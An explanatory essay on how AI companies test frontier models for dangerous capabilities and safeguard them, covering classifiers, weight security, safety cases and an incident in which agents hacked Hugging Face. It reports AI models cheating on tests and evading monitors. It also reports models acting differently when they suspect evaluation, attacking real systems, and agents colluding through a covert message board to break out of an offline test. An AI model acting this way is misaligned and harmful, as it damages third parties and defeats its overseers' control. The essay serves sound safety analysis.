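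Refusals can distort a score just as badly. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 could break out of a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the model refused to try in 64 percent of runs and succeeded in 45 percent of the rest. Counting refusals as failures would cut the success rate to about 16 percent. That figure describes what the model did when asked, but 45 percent is closer to what somebody could achieve with a copy that no longer refuses.

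Weak elicitation is dangerous because it produces low scores that are falsely reassuring. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, but began tracking such gaps. Testers can leave a margin for techniques that attackers may discover later, but nobody knows how large that margin should be. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them when a better technique appears.

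### Automated tests

Most assessments begin with automated tests, which are cheap enough to run on many versions of a model. For biology and chemistry, Google uses multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. As Karnofsky described, a low score on such tests is much better evidence that a model is below a threshold than a high score is that it has reached one. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly over Google's previous best model on one set of questions, particularly those about cloning, but showed no significant change on another set about troubleshooting virology experiments.

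A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. Google's cyber benchmark had 12 hard challenges, each covering a single task such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of them and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. If the next model solves all 12, the benchmark won't show whether it is slightly or vastly better. Google had anticipated this and commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, with several stages to complete in order. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that the model was above its alert threshold but below the Critical level.

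The new results support that conclusion less firmly than the score of 0 out of 13 suggests. A model reaches Google's Critical level if it gives attackers enough help to add severe expected harm, and it can help a great deal without finishing an attack alone. A skilled criminal might give this model the individual tasks, on which it scored 11 out of 12, and do the rest. An all-or-nothing score also doesn't show whether the model failed at the first stage or the last. Google's experts reviewed the detailed results before deciding, so the decision rests on their judgment as well as the score.

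Contaminated test data leads testers to overestimate a model's ability, the opposite of the error caused by weak elicitation. If the questions and answers were in the model's training data, it can score well from memory. A low score is still good evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a high score is hard to interpret, and testers may be tempted to dismiss a real improvement as memorization. They can guard against this by writing new questions and keeping them private, or by comparing scores on old and newly written versions of the same problem.

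Models can also cheat. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts on 2 of the 11 challenges it solved. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that it could probably have solved both properly, and counted them. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own capability tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. In one of its cyber tests, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. Judged by score alone, the model would have failed the test, even though it showed considerable skill and persistence.

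### Experts and volunteers

Experts can ask follow-up questions and notice when a fluent answer is useless. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google's experts divided weapons scenarios into stages, recorded what someone could find online at each stage, and tried to get something better from the model. They found that the model mostly saved time. Its answers were accurate but usually lacked the detail or the correct sequence of steps that an attacker with modest resources would need. In the nuclear scenarios, its answers were generally accurate and usable but offered little that was not already online. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks also found that the model saved time for technically trained users. People with less training benefited minimally, and the model sometimes made things worse for them.

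This evidence depends on an assumption about what holds attackers back. If making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn in the lab and rarely write down, then a model that only supplies text leaves the main obstacle in place. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute this. They argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. The case makes it hard to assume that tacit knowledge will stop attackers, although one chemist's success does not show that biology is equally easy for beginners.

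An uplift study tests the question directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and comparing how well they do. Google drew on preliminary results from a Panoplia Laboratories laboratory trial that the industry's Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded. Novices attempted practical work relevant to a biological threat, either with AI models or with internet access only. Google took the results as consistent with its other evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give attackers dangerous help. The trial had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, because laboratory studies take so long that developers have often released a newer model before the results are ready.

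Small trials can also miss substantial uplift. If 30 novices try a task with a model's help and all fail, the usual 95 percent confidence limit still allows a true success rate of nearly 10 percent. That is about the level Karnofsky suggested might count as a substantial chance of producing a weapon. Comparing two groups takes even more people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent, researchers would need about 680 people in each group, which few laboratories could manage.

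Online studies can be much larger. Google recruited 610 people in Britain through the research platform Prolific to test whether its models could manipulate them. Of these, 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a particular position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments about the topic. Google measured people's opinions before and after, and whether they were then willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

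On most measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both changed people's beliefs or behavior significantly more than the flashcards did. Google found no significant difference between the two models, and neither came near the alert threshold. In a separate test with simulated users, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, but Google saw no sign that this made it more effective.

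The comparison with flashcards is the more useful one because flashcards are a fixed baseline, like the 2023 models in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. But the study reveals little about the high-stakes situations that Google's threshold specifies. Persuading a stranger to sign a petition is much easier than persuading an official to betray a secret, and a review board would probably not approve an experiment on the latter.

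### From evidence to a conclusion

Google's experts weigh all this evidence by overall judgment rather than by formula, and how they frame the question affects the result. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did better on some of the biology questions but did not set off the alert, though Google kept the safeguards in place. Google had meanwhile revised its method to estimate real-world harm more directly instead of looking mainly at capability. The new method may well be an improvement, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the difference in results came from the method and how much from the model.

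Google also ran much of its testing on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then checked that the final version had not changed materially. This is a common compromise, since waiting to test the final version would delay every release by weeks.

As models improved, developers needed a different kind of evidence to judge whether they could automate AI research. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of research tasks that take people several hours each, and gave it 16 two-hour attempts at each one. The combined score was far below the alert threshold. Google reasoned that a model that did this poorly on a narrow set of tasks was unlikely to be speeding up AI research as a whole. A high score on five short tasks, however, would not have shown that a model could run a research program.

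By October 2026 Google was examining its own research instead. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

Google's framework explains why observing real work has an advantage over benchmarks. Attackers may try harder than Google to get a model's help with a weapon, but Google doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. If its own engineers can't get a model to speed up their work, probably nobody else can yet. However, an acceleration shows up in a company's progress only after it has begun, and someone still has to determine the cause.

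Anthropic now states its uncertainty when it reports its conclusions. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Anthropic judges the model to be below the threshold for novel weapons, but "with some uncertainty". This is more informative than "not reached" alone, although it would help to know how much uncertainty Anthropic would accept before treating the threshold as crossed.

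### Claude Opus 4.6 and the sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which meant being able to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic's policy allowed it to rule this out if a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once models can complete such tasks, somebody also has to judge abilities that are much harder to score, such as choosing sensible experiments, noticing a suspicious result and keeping a project going for weeks.

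Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it was uneasy about how much that determination depended on subjective assessments. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised not to rely on such assessments alone and to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Each report would examine whether the model might covertly undermine the work people gave it. Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

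The report included much of what Anthropic would have had to document if the model had crossed the threshold. Its policy then required a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. The other requirement was ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had adopted for Opus 4 the year before. So if the determination was wrong, the company had already done much of what the policy required for a model past the threshold.

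This was a sensible way to handle a close call, but it strained Anthropic's own rule, which told the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold whenever it could not make the case that the model was safely below it. When a company finds a threshold increasingly hard to rule out and then determines that the model has not crossed it, readers must trust a judgment they cannot check.

Later assessments have relied on similar evidence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested how well the model could speed up the training of a small language model, and also used a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

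### Models that suspect a test

Once a company can no longer argue that a model is incapable of sabotage, it has to argue that the model is not inclined to attempt it. Evidence for this is only reliable if the model behaves the same way when it thinks it is being tested as when it thinks its actions are real. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

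A model that suspects it is being tested can make itself look safer than it is. It may behave better than usual in a test of its conduct, or deliberately do worse in a test of a dangerous ability. Google's Argon assessment examined both test awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of its work on weapons.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily change its behavior. Many test scenarios are contrived, and an intelligent model ought to notice. Anthropic's own audits, in which an investigator examines the model's internal states, provide a more worrying measure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the audits connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether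 those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot know how far to discount the good results.

Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no sabotage. Taken at face value, this puts the true rate below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If they trust only the 4 percent of runs in which the model never raised the possibility of a test, they have 40 runs left, and the true rate could be as high as about 7 percent. Even those 40 runs may be unreliable, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examine both how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do so.

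XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize the evaluation. The two explanations have opposite implications for release, and scores from the same tests cannot show which is correct. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

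Bad behavior is better evidence than good behavior here. During one of the institute's cyber tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do as much damage as one that does not care about harm. The researchers advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes that nothing is real.

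Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by making sure that tools return plausible data, since inconsistencies reveal to the model that it is being tested. They can also gather evidence from other sources. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by using other AI agents to look for misbehavior. Monitoring real work largely avoids the realism problem, but it can begin only once people are using the model, which is too late for any threshold that requires safeguards before then.

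## Safeguards against misuse and theft

When a model reaches a capability threshold for weapons or hacking, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the company has to keep that capability away from people who would use it to cause harm. An outsider could use the product, directly or through another company's software, and get the model to answer a request it should refuse. An outsider could also steal the weights and run the model privately, which is harder.

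Misuse and theft need separate protections. Guarding the weights does not stop a customer from using the product to cause harm, and most safeguards against misuse work only while the company is running the model. On its own servers, a company can inspect every request, cut off an answer halfway and close an account, but it cannot do any of this with a stolen or published copy. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic warned that its misuse safeguards might be unable to pass their tests if it released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune a model without checks.

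### The layers between a user and a harmful answer

Developers start by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. A novice trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use.

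Companies add classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block whatever looks dangerous. Account checks make it harder for banned users to return under new names, and let a company reserve some abilities for users it has vetted. Slower and more expensive models can check conversations afterwards for patterns that no single message would reveal. When testing or monitoring finds a new weakness, the company retrains its classifiers to fix it.

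OpenAI suggests measuring some of these layers by, for example, timing how long a company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak or counting how many accounts its testers create before anyone notices. These measurements matter because nobody expects the outer layers to be perfect. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard called for evidence that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, and that the company would find and fix any breach before it made much difference.

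Monitoring and rapid response probably protect better against biological misuse than against cyberattacks. Someone developing a biological weapon may need a model's advice for months, so a company that closes a hole in its safeguards within days leaves them with only part of what they need. A hacker who wants one working exploit may be finished in an afternoon, so protection against cyberattacks depends more on blocking harmful answers immediately.

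In September 2026, the American news station WDBO reported that Anthropic had caught people trying to use its models to help with biological research that might have led to a weapon.

### Trials of constitutional classifiers

The most detailed public evidence on any of these layers concerns Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of example requests and answers of both kinds, which the researchers translated and rephrased to add variety. They used these examples to train one classifier to read requests and another to read answers. The second scores an answer as the model writes it,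 so it can stop the model mid-sentence. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

The researchers then invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them were active, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

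The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it against kinds of automated attacks that were not in its training data. It blocked more than 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for a model that relied on refusal training alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, with a larger increase for questions about chemistry, and added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model.

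Thus, one system underwent thousands of hours of human attack, and a different one had the low refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers turned up one universal jailbreak.

In the first trial, the classifiers provided most of the protection against people who were trying hard to get harmful answers. On a sample of the participants' prompts, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16 percent of the time. Refusal training reduced this only to 14 percent, but adding the request classifier brought it down to 2 percent, and adding the answer classifier brought it to 0.5 percent.

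Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project has ten steps, and an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker cannot fill the gaps from another source. The researchers offer this calculation only as an illustration.

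The newest published version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), requires much less computation. It replaces the separate classifiers with one that evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. A simpler check, called a probe, runs first and looks for signs of harmful content in the numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the full classifier. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block.

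The table shows how the design changed from the previous generation to the final system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that, on more than five of eight test questions, got answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost of the classifiers (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
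|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, large one second | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system costs roughly 1 percent as much as running the model, which removes most of the commercial argument against using it. The drop in wrongful refusals is less impressive than the 87 percent Anthropic advertises. That figure is based on a fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but Cunningham and colleagues measured the previous generation themselves and got 0.073 percent, which makes the drop just under a third.

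The improvement in robustness is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. With only one discovery, the 95 percent confidence interval for the discovery rate runs from almost zero to 28 per million attempts, which includes the previous generation's rate. Paid volunteers are also not the most capable attackers. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the bounty program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

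### Rare attackers and common false alarms

Attackers are so rare that even with an error rate of 0.05 percent, most flags will fall on innocent people. Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in a million is malicious and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. Out of a million requests, it flags about a thousand harmless ones and, at best, one malicious one. A flag therefore raises the chance that a request is malicious from one in a million to about one in a thousand. That may justify withholding an answer, but it is far too weak to justify banning someone or calling the police.

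A second check makes it far more likely that a flagged request is malicious. Suppose the company receives a billion requests, 1,000 of them malicious. Each check catches 95 percent of the malicious requests that reach it, and the second wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless requests that the first passes to it.

| Illustrative example | Harmless requests flagged | Malicious requests flagged | Harmless flags for each malicious one |
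|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | about 1,000,000 | 950 | about 1,050 |
| After the second check | about 10,000 | about 900 | about 11 |

Human reviewers could look at 11,000 conversations, but not a million. However, adding the second check lets about 50 more malicious requests through, because both checks must now agree before the company acts. The company can compensate by making the first check more sensitive, since a wrong flag there only uses some extra computing. This is why the probe in Anthropic's newest system can escalate 5.5 percent of traffic while the whole system refuses only 0.05 percent.

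The arithmetic holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will often be wrong about the same requests, so the second adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

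Monitoring accounts as well as single requests also helps detect misuse. An ordinary user will rarely trigger several flags by chance, so repeated flags are much stronger evidence than one. Virologists are an exception, because their normal work will repeatedly trigger a biology classifier. The company has to find out who they are, which it can't do by tuning the classifier.

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so most people who set off a false alarm got a weaker answer instead of none. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards across all topics triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That is a far higher rate than 0.05 percent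 of queries, even allowing for sessions that contain many queries.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and reported that about 85 percent fewer biology questions went to the weaker model, though questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still did. For cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 because the newer model was more capable. A classifier's refusal rate therefore depends on how dangerous the company considers the model it protects, and a low rate does not always mean a better safeguard.

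### Five levels of security for the weights

Companies usually describe protection against theft by the kind of attacker it should defeat. The research organization RAND set out the most widely used scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each of the scale's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) should stop a more capable class of attacker than the level before it, as well as all weaker attackers.

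| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

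Higher security levels cost more money and slow research by making it harder for staff to access the models they work on. A company therefore has to decide which kinds of thieves to defend against.

Google uses RAND's scale to define its security requirements. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. Google recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that can do the work of any of its AI research teams. It also allows itself to accept weaker security if, for example, similar models elsewhere are less protected.

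Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as the company defined it in May 2025, listed the attackers it covered instead of citing a security level. These were criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that attack many targets at once. State programs that single out Anthropic were outside its scope, as were about ten other groups with comparable resources. That puts ASL-3 close to SL3 for attacks from outside. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees for security or closely related work.

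OpenAI requires a list of practices for a High model, including strict limits on who has access, multi-factor authentication, encryption and outside audits. These are sensible, but OpenAI names neither a RAND level nor an attacker that the measures must defeat. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had adopted every practice without learning whether a criminal syndicate could still steal the weights.

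Google justifies its modest security level for biological weapons by arguing that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is true of a lone amateur, but an amateur could use weights that someone else stole. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or a state could steal them and lose control of its copy. Once somebody posts the weights online, the amateur needs no hacking skill to get them. The required security level should therefore depend on anyone who might plausibly steal the weights and fail to keep them private.

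### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state. A footnote defined sophisticated insiders as employees who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. The standard still required protection against basic insiders, who had no such access.

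Two dangers called for ASL-3 security, weapons and automated research, and Anthropic reasoned differently about each. For weapons, it worried mainly that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. In its view, the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. For automated research, the danger was a model that sabotaged the company from within, which it could do without stealing anything.

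Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that month that the change might be large. Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees could get this kind of access, and at an AI company they could be a high proportion of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against organized crime without meeting the original standard, because criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account.

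Greenblatt's second point is hard to answer. A company can decide not to worry about disloyal employees, but an outsider who takes over an employee's computer has the same access as the employee, and ASL-3 was supposed to stop that outsider. Anthropic's reasoning about jailbreaks is sounder, at least while jailbreaks are easy to find. But as classifiers improve, theft makes up more of the remaining risk, and the case for leaving out insiders gets weaker.

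The change looked worse because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it, eight days before announcing its first ASL-3 model. An essay published around the launch, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, made the broader accusation.

### The first activations

That first model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025 with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on them early because it expected one of its next models to need them. If-then commitments should involve this kind of early preparation, since the release would otherwise have had to wait for the safeguards. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard.

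OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's safeguards also use checks in sequence. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology, and only the biology conversations go on to a second check that uses more compute.

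In February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating for cybersecurity, unlike one for biology, also requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model widely inside the company, because a misaligned model that is skilled at hacking could attack OpenAI's systems. For Astra, which reached Critical, the safeguards had to cover development as well.

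In all three cases the company acted on doubt, before it had proof of a dangerous ability, so the designations are weak evidence about what the models could do. They are better evidence that a company will apply safeguards early when they are ready and the product can still go on sale.

### Adding up the remaining risk

Somebody still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A safety case turns the evidence into a judgment about residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. It starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not materially raise the chance of a biological attack", then breaks it into smaller claims that people can test and gives evidence for each.

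For a biological threshold, the argument might rest on four smaller claims. Bounty results support the first, that users cannot reliably get dangerous help from the product. Repair times support the second, that the company will notice and fix any jailbreak before an attacker can finish a project. Identity checks support the third, that vetted users with fewer restrictions will not misuse their access. Simulated break-ins support the fourth, that nobody likely to spread the weights can steal them. If any of these claims is false, the conclusion no longer follows, however strong the evidence for the others.

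This example uses invented numbers to show how the risks from misuse and theft add up. Suppose 20 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and an unguarded model would let 2 percent of them succeed where they would otherwise have failed. Without safeguards, the model adds an average of 0.4 successful attacks a year. If the product's safeguards fail against 5 percent of these people, the figure falls to 0.02. A 1 percent chance that the weights leak during the year and give everyone an unguarded copy adds another 0.004, for a total of 0.024, or about one attack in 40 years.

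With a 5 percent chance of a leak, theft would contribute 0.02 expected attacks a year, as much as misuse of the product, so even a perfect classifier could only halve the total. A company can fix a jailbreak within days, but after a leak the full 0.4 attacks a year would continue for as long as the model remained useful to attackers.

The calculation also shows how a safety case can mislead. The 5 percent failure rate measures something different from the 95 percent of attacks that Anthropic's classifiers blocked, because Anthropic's test used a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker learns from each refusal and tries again. An average failure rate also obscures periods when many attacks succeed at once. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, it works for all 20 attackers until the company fixes it.

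The companies differ in how formal they make the argument. Google, which requires a safety case only at its Critical levels, can consider how many people will have access, how often anyone has attempted this kind of misuse, and what other public models already offer. OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the evidence that each safeguard works, the residual risk and any limitations. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers each threat in a similar order and includes evidence on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks were and how the company dealt with them. To release a model, Google requires an "acceptable" level of risk, and OpenAI requires that the risk be "sufficiently" minimized. Neither gives a number, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same safety case.

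A safety case also depends on the safeguards being switched on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and it began the month Anthropic activated ASL-3. It did not make the classifier trials less accurate, but their results did not apply to traffic that never passed through a classifier. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict.

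## Safeguards during training and internal use

Most safeguards against misuse protect models that customers can already use. These safeguards come too late to prevent theft of the weights before release, or to stop a model from attacking other systems during a test. They also don't address a model that speeds up AI research, because the company's own researchers can use it even if customers never do.

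A rule tied to release would never apply to a model that is only used internally, however capable it was. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release the model, and that the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

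### What the frameworks require before internal use

All three main frameworks have rules for models that are still inside the company, but the rules differ in what triggers them and how much they require.

| Framework | Trigger | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A High rating for cybersecurity | Have safeguards against misalignment before staff use the model widely |
| OpenAI | A Critical rating | Have safeguards in place during development |
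| Google | A Critical level for AI research | Make a safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic | A finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Publish an analysis within 30 days |

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the strictest. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as a commitment to pause development to give the company time to work out further safeguards. The rule for High models depends on how widely staff use the model, so it may not cover a small research project.

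Google added its rule in September 2025 to address a danger that comes mostly from internal use. For other dangers, Google recommends a level of security for the model weights. That security is designed to prevent theft and would do less to contain a model that is itself the attacker.

Anthropic's rule requires the company to publish, but it does not stop staff from using the model in the meantime. Outsiders do learn from the publication that the model exists. For example, the public learned about Model 2 from one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

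These rules also assume that the company knows what its model can do. The company can find out only by running the model, usually with the safeguards off, so the test itself may be the first dangerous use, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as code execution. Without being instructed to, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

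The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the most the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of the activity. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation.

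Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for another way to score. They discovered that they could leave one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and reach the internet through it. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

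Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack gained them nothing. Of the agents that recognized the attack was outside their task, some refused to take part and others carried on.

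OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked the server out. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

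Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. After an alert on 19 July about unusual activity on its internal systems, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI has monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI had concentrated them on the uses it considered riskiest, such as large training runs and agents that its staff used for coding. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the research model could do.

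More monitoring would not have fixed the failure in June, though, because the responders had an alert, correctly identified its cause and still let the run continue. They seem to have lacked a rule that required them to stop it.

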